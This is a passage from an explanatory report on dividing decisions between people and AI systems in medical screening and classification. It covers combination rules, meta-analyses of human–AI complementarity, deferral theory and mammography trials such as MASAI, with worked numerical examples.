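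Suppose the imaginary hospital's two readers both examine all 10,000 scans without seeing each other's answers. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the scans the AI gets wrong are no harder for the human than other scans with the same true condition. The human misses 20 percent of diseased scans, so the human also misses 2 of the 10 that the AI misses. The human raises false alarms on about 2 percent of healthy scans, including about 8 of the 390 that the AI wrongly flags.

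With the "either" rule, the hospital flags a scan if at least one reader flags it. It misses only the 2 diseased scans that both readers miss, but it raises 200 + 390 − 8 = 582 false alarms. With the "both" rule, the hospital flags a scan only if both readers flag it. The only false alarms are then the 8 that the readers share, but a miss by either reader clears a diseased scan, so there are 20 + 10 − 2 = 28 misses.

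| | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Total cost if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms | Total cost if a miss is as bad as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 20 | 200 | 220 | 1,200 | 400 |
| AI alone | 10 | 390 | 400 | 890 | 490 |
| "Either" rule | 2 | 582 | 584 | 682 | 602 |
| "Both" rule | 28 | 8 | 36 | 1,408 | 288 |

The "either" rule is best at a cost ratio of 50, and the "both" rule is best at 10. At ratios between about 21 and 24, the AI alone beats both rules, so combining readers in these ways doesn't always help, even when they are independent.

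Complementarity is usually defined by accuracy, which counts all errors equally, so only the "both" rule has it. The "either" rule makes more errors than each reader does alone, yet the hospital should choose it if one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms. A hospital reading a study of complementarity should therefore check whether the researchers weighed misses and false alarms as it would.

The good results also depend on the errors being independent. Suppose the 10 diseased scans the AI misses are all among the 20 that the human misses, perhaps because the tumours are very faint. The "either" rule then leaves 10 misses, and at a cost ratio of 50 its total is 10 × 50 + 582 = 1,082. That is worse than the AI's 890, because the human adds 192 false alarms without finding any extra cases. The rule beats the AI alone only if the readers share 6 misses or fewer.

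The "both" rule flags a scan only when both readers recognise the disease, so it misses fewer cases when the readers' misses fall on the same scans. With complete overlap, it misses 20 cases instead of 28, and its weighted error total falls from 288 to 208 if each miss counts as ten false alarms. Shared false alarms help the "either" rule and hurt the "both" rule.

In practice, the human and the AI probably share more errors than they would if their errors were independent, because they look at the same image and many AI systems learned from labels that people supplied. Showing the human the AI's answer first would increase the overlap, because automation bias would lead the human to copy some of the AI's errors. The hospital can measure the overlap by having both read the scans separately and counting the misses they share. But the AI misses only 10 cases per 10,000 scans, so the hospital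 would need many batches to get a reliable figure.

### What happened in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone.

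The results depended heavily on which party that was. When people were better alone, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design, with an equally accurate AI, on different tasks:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
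| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. People who are right only 55 percent of the time when identifying fake reviews have little basis for telling a good suggestion from a bad one. They also have less to add, because they get few cases right that the AI gets wrong.

In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no clear difference on average. The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as most high-stakes decisions require. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average gain was 0.19, though this could easily be due to chance.

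The AI in these experiments is now outdated, but newer experiments have produced the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by the same researchers, covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier review. Across 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the difference to 0.20. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways.

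AI agents found the papers for the update, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only small samples of this work, although a second AI from another company found no wrong figures in 30 papers. In both reviews, results also varied so much between experiments that neither average is a good prediction for a particular hospital.

### How disagreements end

An average loss doesn't show which decisions caused it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) traced the losses and gains in seven medical studies. In each, clinicians judged a case, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. The first judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns. The table gives the counts for a study of knee MRI scans with a simulated AI, and for a study of growths in the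 bowel with a real one.

| Clinician's first answer | AI's answer | Final decision | Knee MRI | Bowel growths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |
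| **Accuracy: clinician, AI, final** | | | **0.76, 0.80, 0.77** | **0.77, 0.73, 0.80** |

Suppose for the moment that when the clinician and the AI agree, the final decision is always the answer they share. The final decision can then differ from the AI's answer only when the clinician disagrees with the AI and sticks to the first answer. It can differ from the clinician's first answer only when the clinician switches. So:

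correct final decisions − correct AI answers = times the clinician rightly stuck − times the clinician wrongly stuck

correct final decisions − correct first answers = times the clinician rightly switched − times the clinician wrongly switched

Campagner and colleagues say that human correction holds if clinicians who keep their own answer when the AI disagrees are right more often than wrong, and that algorithmic correction holds if clinicians who switch to the AI's answer are right more often than wrong. Suppose the final decision always keeps an answer that the clinician and the AI agree on. They prove that the combined system is then more accurate than either alone, which they call complementarity, if and only if both conditions hold. If the AI is known to be more accurate than the clinician, it is enough to test human correction, since a system that beats the AI must also beat the clinician.

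In the knee study, the radiologists stuck to their own answer in 440 disagreements and were right in only 202, so human correction failed. They switched in 67 disagreements and were right in 46, so algorithmic correction held. They also abandoned an answer that they shared with the AI 12 times, and 11 of those changes were mistakes. A more general version of the theorem allows for such cases by adding them to both equations. Altogether the radiologists made 1,196 correct decisions, which is 15 more than without the AI and 46 fewer than the AI alone. (The counts add up to 1,548 decisions, although 12 radiologists classifying 120 lesions should have made 1,440. Campagner and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

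In the bowel study, the doctors kept their own answer in 1,205 disagreements with the AI and were right in 954. They switched in 1,367 and were right in 827. Both conditions held, and the doctors made 359 more correct decisions than they had alone and 775 more than the AI.

Complementarity appeared in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can make people rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors, but their counts don't fit that explanation well. In all four studies, clinicians wrongly stuck to their own answer far more often than they wrongly switched to the AI's (238 times versus 21 in the knee study, and 649 versus 75 in a study of possible bleeding in the gut). These clinicians would have been more accurate if they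 had accepted every answer the AI gave.

The theorem is little more than a way of counting results, because nobody can check its conditions without knowing the final decisions and the right answers. It therefore can't predict whether a new system will have complementarity. But a hospital that has run a trial can use the counts to see whether its doctors need to resist the AI more or listen to it more.

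The conditions also give misses and false alarms equal weight. At the imaginary hospital, when the "either" rule follows the human over the AI, it catches 8 diseased scans and adds 192 false alarms. When it follows the AI over the human, it catches 18 and adds 382. With equal weights, both conditions fail by a wide margin. But if each miss counts as 50 false alarms, the extra catches count as 400 and 900 false alarms, and both conditions hold.

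### How good was the AI in the bowel study?

The bowel study is the clearer of these two cases, but the size of the benefit from collaboration depends on how one scores the AI. In the original experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) asked 21 endoscopists to classify growths in 504 video clips. Laboratory examination of the tissue supplied the correct answers. The AI's output could change from one frame to the next, so the endoscopists also had to report what they took its overall classification to be.

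The AI's accuracy of 73 percent counts outputs as errors if the endoscopist found them uncertain or didn't notice them. Without those cases, the AI was right 84.9 percent of the time. When a computer program interpreted the same output, the AI scored 79.3 percent, even with uncertain results counted as errors. The doctors scored 80.2 percent with the AI's help, so their lead over the AI is about 1 percentage point by that measure, rather than 7.

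The hospital might have done just as well by using the AI's answer whenever the endoscopist could make out a definite one, and the endoscopist's own answer for the remaining 1,498 decisions. This would have matched the actual result if the endoscopists got about 52 percent of those decisions right. They got 77 percent right overall without the AI, although the uncertain cases were probably harder than average.

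Every endoscopist did the session without the AI first, so practice may explain a little of the improvement. But they received no feedback, and at least two weeks passed before they saw the same clips again. The finding that the AI helped the doctors is therefore fairly solid, though there is weaker support for the finding that they beat the AI.

### Broken-leg cases

To beat a more accurate AI, a person has to recognise some of the cases it gets wrong. Meehl's example was a formula that gives a high probability that someone will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg can safely predict that they won't. Researchers now use "broken leg" for any case in which a person correctly overrules a formula or an AI, usually because of a fact it doesn't take into account. For example, a radiologist might know that a suspicious shadow is a scar from an operation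 last year.

People see exceptions where there aren't any. A doctor can nearly always find something unusual about a patient, but most unusual facts don't change the answer. Human correction helps only if the person finds more real exceptions than imaginary ones. The radiologists in the knee study found 202 real exceptions and 238 imaginary ones, so their corrections did slightly more harm than good.

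The endoscopists did better although they watched the same videos as the AI and had no other information about the patients. Reverberi and colleagues attribute this to the endoscopists' good sense of when they and the AI were each reliable. The endoscopists judged the AI's confidence from how steady its output was. The AI was right 91 percent of the time when they rated its confidence as very high and 67 percent when they rated it as very low. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 89 percent of the time if its confidence seemed very high and 28 percent if it seemed very low. They also kept their own answers more often when they were confident in them, and their confidence was a good guide to their accuracy.

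The simple rule of going with whoever is more confident isn't safe, even when the person and the AI are both well calibrated.

### Why good calibration isn't enough

In an invented set of 200 cases, a person and an AI each assign each case either an 80 percent or a 30 percent chance of having some condition. The table shows two possible sets of true outcomes.

| Person's estimate | AI's estimate | Cases | Have the condition, version A | Have the condition, version B |
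|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 80% | 30% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 30% | 80% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 30% | 30% | 80 | 30 | 10 |

The person and the AI are perfectly calibrated in both versions. For example, the person gives 100 cases an 80 percent chance of having the condition, and exactly 80 of them have it. Working alone, each would also be right in 150 of the 200 cases, or 75 percent, by flagging those with a chance above 50 percent.

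An estimate of 80 percent is more confident than one of 30 percent because it is further from one half. Going with the more confident party therefore means flagging all 40 cases on which they disagree. This raises accuracy to 85 percent in version B but lowers it to 65 percent in version A, which is worse than either party alone. Averaging the two estimates gives 55 percent, so it flags the same cases and has the same results. The "both" rule does the reverse, with 85 percent accuracy in version A and 65 percent in version B. The estimates alone are not enough to tell which version is true, so someone has to look at how past disagreements turned out.

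Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied fixed rules that turn the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes or a no. They called a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party. They proved that, with one exception, the only rules that meet even this very low standard are those that always follow the same party. For any other rule, they showed how to construct a situation in which it is less accurate than every party.

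The exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. It is then always right, so a rule can safely follow it. Being 95 percent sure isn't enough, because a party that is right in 95 percent of such cases may be right much less often when the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting either the person or the AI make the decisions while the other overrules only obvious mistakes. A real broken leg would justify overruling a decision, but a vague feeling that a patient is unusual would not.

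The theorem doesn't rule out complementarity, because it concerns guarantees that hold in every possible situation, and a hospital only has to deal with its own. Peng and colleagues identify two ways to get a guarantee. The first is for the parties' errors to be independent, as in the hospital example, but designers can't simply make a person's errors independent of an AI's. The second is to collect data on how the person and the AI behave on the same cases, and on the right answers, to learn whom to follow in each kind of disagreement. The theorem also covers only rules that use the stated probabilities alone. A doctor who looks at the case again has more information, which is why Campagner and colleagues allow the final decision to depend on the details of each case.

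### Errors that cancel out

Often nobody has those data, because the AI is new or the right answers take years to arrive. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when a person can still be sure of benefiting from the AI. Their decision-maker has to estimate a quantity, such as the effect of an experimental treatment. This person knows how accurate their own estimates are, and can learn how the AI's estimates compare with their own by asking it many questions. Only the relationship between the AI's estimates and the truth is unknown.

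A person can always use an AI's estimates to improve their own if the AI's estimates have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. Negative correlation is ideal because the AI then tends to guess too low when the person guesses too high, so the errors partly cancel out. When both conditions hold, the person can find the part of the AI's estimate that their own wouldn't have predicted and adjust their answer slightly in that direction.

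If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed improvement is possible only when:

*γ* < *δ* × *n*

Here *γ* is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors, *δ* is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is due to error. The more errors the two parties share, the better the AI or the worse the person has to be. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation, because the person then benefits from the AI mainly when their own estimates are poor. Their standard is also easier to meet than complementarity, since they compare the combination only with the person alone.

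Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between the errors in human forecasts and those in forecasts by GPT-5 models. It was 0.96 on questions from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting problems, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Some correlation is natural, because an unexpected event makes both human and AI forecasts wrong. The 0.96 may also partly reflect a problem with the data. The raw human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, more than twice the 0.25 that would result from answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question.

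The researchers then tried to make the errors less similar by changing the instructions, such as telling the model to argue against the obvious answer or to look for factors that others had overlooked. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 attempts, which was on the social science experiments. There, the model's own forecasts became less accurate, but the combination became slightly more accurate, with its mean squared error falling from 0.00510 to 0.00490. The gain is small and comes from a model well behind those of late 2026, so it is better evidence that a less accurate model can improve the combination than that clever instructions will produce this effect.

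### Counting the same evidence twice

At the hospital, a flag from the human reader is right 29 percent of the time and a flag from the AI is right 19 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they both flag 72 diseased scans and 8 healthy ones, so the AI's agreement with a human flag raises the probability of disease from 29 to 90 percent. But if the same harmless shadows trigger false alarms from both, all 200 of the human's false alarms could be among the AI's 390. Then 272 scans would have two flags, and only 26 percent of those would show disease. A doctor who assumed independence would be 90 percent sure of disease in each of these scans, though most of them are healthy.

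Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models its effect on people who use AI. In the model, there are many small clues about an unknown quantity. The person and the AI each have some of these clues and average them. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the person and the AI have five clues each and three are the same, λ is 0.6. A person who treats the AI's estimate as independent counts those three clues twice.

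The average squared error of this person's final estimate is:

1 ÷ *T* + 2*λa* ÷ *T*²

Here *a* is the strength of the AI's evidence, and *T* is *a* plus the strength of the person's evidence plus the strength of what everyone knew beforehand. The second term is the penalty for overlap, which is zero when λ is zero. In the table, λ is 0.6, and the person's evidence and the prior knowledge each have a strength of 1. Lower numbers are better.

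| Strength of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double-counting | Person with AI, ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weakest AI has useful information, since someone who used it ideally would become more accurate. But it makes the double-counting person slightly less accurate, because most of its information repeats what the person already knew. With the middle AI, the two together are more accurate than either alone. The strongest AI is more accurate alone than when this person uses it, so the person should leave the decision to it.

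How long the person and the AI together do better than either alone depends on how many of the AI's clues the person already has. If the person has less than half of them, even a weak AI helps. If the person has more than half, a weak AI does harm until it passes a certain strength. In the example, if the person has more than three quarters and double-counts them, the two together never do better than each would alone, however strong the AI is. The hospital should then use the person alone until the AI becomes better, and the AI alone after that.

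Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This conclusion depends heavily on the second condition, because in their model the case for removing the person comes entirely from the person's failure to allow correctly for the clues they share with the AI. A person who allowed for them correctly would always do at least as well with the AI as the AI would alone, however strong it became.

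The conclusion also requires the person and the AI to share some clues. If they share none, double-counting is impossible and the person always adds something. The AI must also be able to improve enough to overtake the person. The AI in the model can learn only from the clues it has access to, so if the most important ones come from talking to the patient or examining them, it may run out of clues before then. Amin and colleagues treat the overlap as stable while the AI uses the same kinds of data, but they accept that new sensors, or a change in what doctors pay attention to, could alter it.

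Some simplifications make the person in the model better than a real one. The person knows exactly how accurate the AI is and makes only one kind of mistake, whereas the radiologists in the knee study gave the AI too little weight. The model also leaves out the cost of the person's time. Including it would favour automation even over people who use the AI perfectly, because they could add almost nothing to a very strong AI.

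Employers can do most about the assumption that people don't improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's first review. It suggests that people and AI together do better when the people find out whether their answers were right and also see explanations from the AI. This comes from comparing studies that differed in many ways, so it still needs a direct test. Feedback is also hard to provide where it would matter most, because misses can take so long to discover.

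## Ways to divide decisions between people and AI

A hospital that uses both radiologists and an AI to read scans has to decide which of them looks at each scan, in what order, and whose answer counts when they disagree. These choices determine which errors reach patients and how much of the radiologists' time goes into catching the rest.

### Advice on every case

In most combined systems, the AI gives advice and a person decides every case. The imaginary hospital's radiologist therefore still reads all 10,000 scans. If her errors and the AI's are independent, they disagree on 600 scans, 26 of which show disease. If she settled every disagreement correctly, only 2 misses and 8 false alarms would remain. If she settled every one wrongly, there would be 28 misses and 582 false alarms. Advice can remove any error that only one of them makes, but it can also lead her to replace a right answer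 with a wrong one.

Alex Moehring and collaborators compared how hundreds of professional radiologists performed with and without AI, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. On average, the radiologists did about the same with the AI as without it, although the AI alone did better than about three quarters of them. They responded to its predictions but gave too much weight to their own judgment and double-counted evidence that they and the AI had in common.

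A designer can also choose when to show the AI's advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies systems in which the person always decides and the designer controls only what the person sees. It describes a 2023 method by Ma and colleagues that estimates how likely the person is to be right on each case. When the person seems more likely to be right than the AI, the system withholds the recommendation or shows it only after the person has answered. This should reduce automation bias, but the person still has to review every case.

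### Deferring uncertain cases

Deferral saves attention because people see only the cases that the AI leaves to them. The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters and in 1970 analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. Under this rule, the machine decides a case unless the expected harm from an error is greater than the harm from rejecting the case. If all errors are equally bad and a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the machine should reject every case in which its answer has less than a 90 percent chance of being right.

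At the hospital, a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms. If a scan has probability *p* of showing disease, the AI's expected loss, measured in false alarms, is 50*p* if it clears the scan and 1 − *p* if it flags it. Suppose that handing a scan to the radiologist is half as bad as a false alarm, counting her time and her own errors. The AI should then hand over every scan with a chance of disease between 1 and 50 percent. That includes a scan with a 5 percent chance, even though it looks fairly safe to clear.

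Chow's rule applies the same penalty every time a machine declines to decide a case. That suits a machine that passes envelopes it can't read to a clerk, but some scans that are hard for an AI will be hard for a radiologist too. Madras and colleagues therefore introduced "learning to defer" in 2018, in which the system also learns how well the person does on different cases. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with turning this into a single problem, in which a system simultaneously learns to make predictions and to choose who decides.

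Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the best possible rule when all errors count equally. The AI should defer when:

chance that the person is right on a case like this > chance that the AI's most likely answer is right

If the AI's confidence in its reading of a scan is 70 percent and the radiologist gets 80 percent of similar scans right, the radiologist should decide. If she gets only 60 percent right, the AI should decide, despite its uncertainty. Chow's rule would treat the two scans alike because it depends only on the AI's confidence.

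Both of these chances have to be well calibrated. Suppose the AI reports 95 percent confidence on a group of scans but is right on only 75 percent of them, while the radiologist would be right on 85 percent. The AI handles the scans and gets 25 percent wrong, when deferring to the radiologist would have reduced that to 15 percent.

The part of the system that decides who gets each case, called the rejector, also needs more than calibration on average. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that it must be calibrated finely enough to find where each party is better. Suppose the radiologist and the AI are each right on 80 percent of 1,000 difficult scans. A system that has only these averages has no reason to prefer either. But the radiologist might be right on 95 percent of one half and 65 percent of the other, and the AI the reverse. A system that could tell the halves apart would get 95 percent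 right by sending each half to whichever party is better at it.

This becomes impossible when the person has information that the system lacks, as in broken-leg cases. A rejector that sees only the image can't tell which scans the radiologist will get right because of something in the patient's file, and more training on images won't fix this. Nalisnick and colleagues also point out that a rejector that could fully predict where everyone errs could make the predictions itself, which would make the team unnecessary.

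Deferral doesn't catch the AI's confident errors, because no person reviews those cases. It also makes the people who receive the deferred cases a bottleneck. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems in which cases queue for experts, and feedback on the experts' accuracy arrives late and only for some cases. For example, once the AI handles a certain kind of scan itself, the hospital no longer finds out how the radiologist would have read those scans.

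A crude rule can avoid many of these problems. If the radiologist reads only the old machine's scans and the AI handles the rest, there are fewer misses and fewer false alarms than with the AI alone, and the radiologist does a fifth of the usual reading. The rule doesn't use the AI's confidence, but it requires someone to have noticed that the AI does badly on the old machine's images.

### Automating the confident cases

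*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) tests deferral against other arrangements unusually carefully. It starts from a function, *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after a calibrated AI has given it probability *x* of being true. Following the AI gives the right answer with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer should let a person decide if *V*(*x*) is higher than that, and automate the decision if it is lower.

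A designer can measure the function once and then forecast the accuracy of arrangements nobody has tried. This works if a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer chose which cases to show them or how much to reveal. That assumption could easily be wrong, so the researchers ran the experiment in two stages, first measuring the function and then testing the forecasts.

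In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about two thirds of which were true. They saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that rose with their accuracy. These are the estimates of *V* at three levels of the AI's probability:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who see the probability |
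|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. The crossover points were at AI probabilities of 33 and 69 percent, so the researchers predicted that the best arrangement would automate every decision outside that range and give people the rest, along with the AI's probability.

In September 2024, the researchers tested five arrangements on a new group of about 2,000 people, each of whom judged eight statements under every arrangement. In the table, statements judged by AI alone count as taking no human time.

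| Arrangement | Forecast accuracy | Actual accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, people decide the rest with AI advice | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automate confident cases, people decide the rest without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything, with a three-level AI signal | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
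| People decide everything, without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The forecasts were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. Automating the confident cases and leaving the rest to people was the most accurate arrangement, 1.6 points better than the AI alone. Advice on the delegated cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, and slowed people slightly. The small gain makes sense, because when an AI defers on cases where its estimate is near 50 percent, its advice can add little information.

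When people had to decide every case, the AI's advice raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. They were still about a point less accurate than the AI alone, and they spent more than twice as long as in the best arrangement. Their accuracy fell short mainly because they were overconfident. In the first stage, 29 percent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. The researchers estimate that accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if people had not trusted their own information too much, but by only 0.1 if they had not neglected the AI's. People also made less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little harm.

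### What a better AI changes

GPT-4o is now old, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave it access to the web. They combined the new model's probabilities with the *V* already measured, without recruiting new participants.

| Estimated accuracy | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with AI advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
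| Best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide in the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

(The GPT-4o figures come from a sample of 5,000 statements and differ slightly from those in the experiment.)

With the newer model, the best division is only about 0.4 points more accurate than full automation. To get one more answer right, people would have to check roughly 35 statements, which would take about 25 minutes at the original participants' speed. That could be worth it for a claim that might ruin somebody's reputation, but not for most of Wikipedia. Giving people the final say on everything would now lower accuracy by more than 3 points.

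Even the estimate of 0.4 points may be too high. It assumes that people would do as well on statements that are hard for GPT-5.6 Sol as they did on those that were hard for GPT-4o, but the former may be harder for people too. The answer key is another source of doubt, because when the researchers examined 20 of the model's supposed errors, they found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

The method should carry over to other yes-or-no decisions more easily than the numbers do. A hospital could estimate its own version of *V* from past cases in which doctors saw an AI's probability, and it could weight a miss as heavily as 50 false alarms instead of counting all errors equally. But it would need many cases with known answers. Fact-checkers can get these from a database, while hospitals often have to wait years for them.

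These results depend on who the people are and what they know. The participants were amateurs, and their judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The judgments of a radiologist and an AI looking at the same image probably overlap more, which would leave the radiologist less to add. But a doctor who can examine the patient may have decisive information that no participant could find with a web search. An earlier study by Agarwal and others found that professional radiologists neglected the AI's information but were not overconfident in their own, so training that helps amateurs may do little for radiologists, and vice versa.

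The finding about advice is probably the most general. If an AI refers to people only the cases where its probability is almost uninformative, showing them that probability can't help much. An AI that pointed to a specific region of an image might help more, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Sorting cases by risk

An AI can also save people's attention without deciding any cases, by determining how many people look at each one. Suppose the imaginary hospital has two radiologists read every scan and flags a scan if either of them does. They make 20,000 readings and, if their errors are independent, miss 4 cases and raise 396 false alarms. If instead two radiologists read only the 480 scans that the AI flags and one reads the other 9,520, there are about 6 misses and 208 false alarms from 10,480 readings. This nearly halves both the false alarms and the readings, but the hospital misses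 about 2 more cases.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested this kind of sorting on real patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups, and later excluded 19 of them. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group, which is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* gives the rule for what happened next:

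| Risk score | Radiologists | AI marks on the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
| 8 to 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

Radiologists were also told to call back the 1 percent of women with the highest risk unless they saw an obvious false alarm. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so no group in the trial used the AI alone.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sánchez adds the detection and workload figures from an earlier analysis of the same women.

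| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years if no other screening is due. They tend to be aggressive, so they include the misses that matter most. The trial's main purpose was to check that the AI didn't lead to many more of them. The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more.

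They narrowly succeeded. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" under a headline about fewer missed cancers. That matches the counts, 82 with AI and 93 without, but the trial doesn't prove that the AI caused the difference. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The interval cancers in the AI group were also less often invasive, large or of an aggressive type, but the researchers present these comparisons only as descriptive.

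The increase in sensitivity is better established (*p* = 0.031), but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers afterwards. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of all known cancers that screening found. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without it. Even if the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would have been about 78 percent. Some of the additional cancers found with the AI might never have caused harm, and as Sánchez points out, MASAI didn't measure this or deaths from breast cancer.

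MASAI is still the best evidence for any way of dividing decisions between people and AI in medicine. It shows that a screening programme can cut its image reading by nearly half without a large increase in dangerous misses or any increase in false alarms. It can't separate the benefit of the sorting from that of the marks on the images, because the same women got both.

### Leaving the low-risk cases unread

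*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial with 31,301 women in which the AI declared low-risk examinations normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The researchers also had every examination read in the standard way to compare the two strategies on the same women. With the AI, the workload was 63.6 percent lower, and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But the number of women called back rose by 14.8 percent, which was more than the researchers had planned to allow.

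The two trials used different rules and different populations, so the increase in recalls doesn't prove that leaving scans unread is worse than having one person read them. The extra recalls must have come from the scans that people did read, because nobody was recalled because of an unread scan. Radiologists may have recalled more people because they knew the easy cases had been removed and expected to find something.

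The Spanish trial also doesn't show how an AI would do entirely alone. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD comes closer. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reports that the study's AI, reading alone, would have found 4.43 cancers per 1,000 women and led to recalls for 1.55 percent of women, compared with 4.50 per 1,000 and 2.93 percent for two radiologists. On those figures, the radiologists caught very few additional cancers and recalled nearly twice as many women. One study with one product isn't enough to justify removing radiologists, but programmes now have a good reason to test AI reading alone.

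### AI as a second reader

Where two people normally read every scan, an AI can replace one of them, with another person consulted only if the remaining reader and the AI disagree. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled studies of this design and found that it detected about as many cancers as two radiologists did. Recalls were 12 percent higher on average, but the estimate ranges from 10 percent lower to 39 percent higher. The reviewers warn that replacing a reader may simply shift work from reading scans to settling disagreements. Designs in which the AI sorted cases reduced recalls by 11 percent and first readings by 44 to 70 percent. Most of these studies simulated the designs on old records, so nobody could react to the AI.

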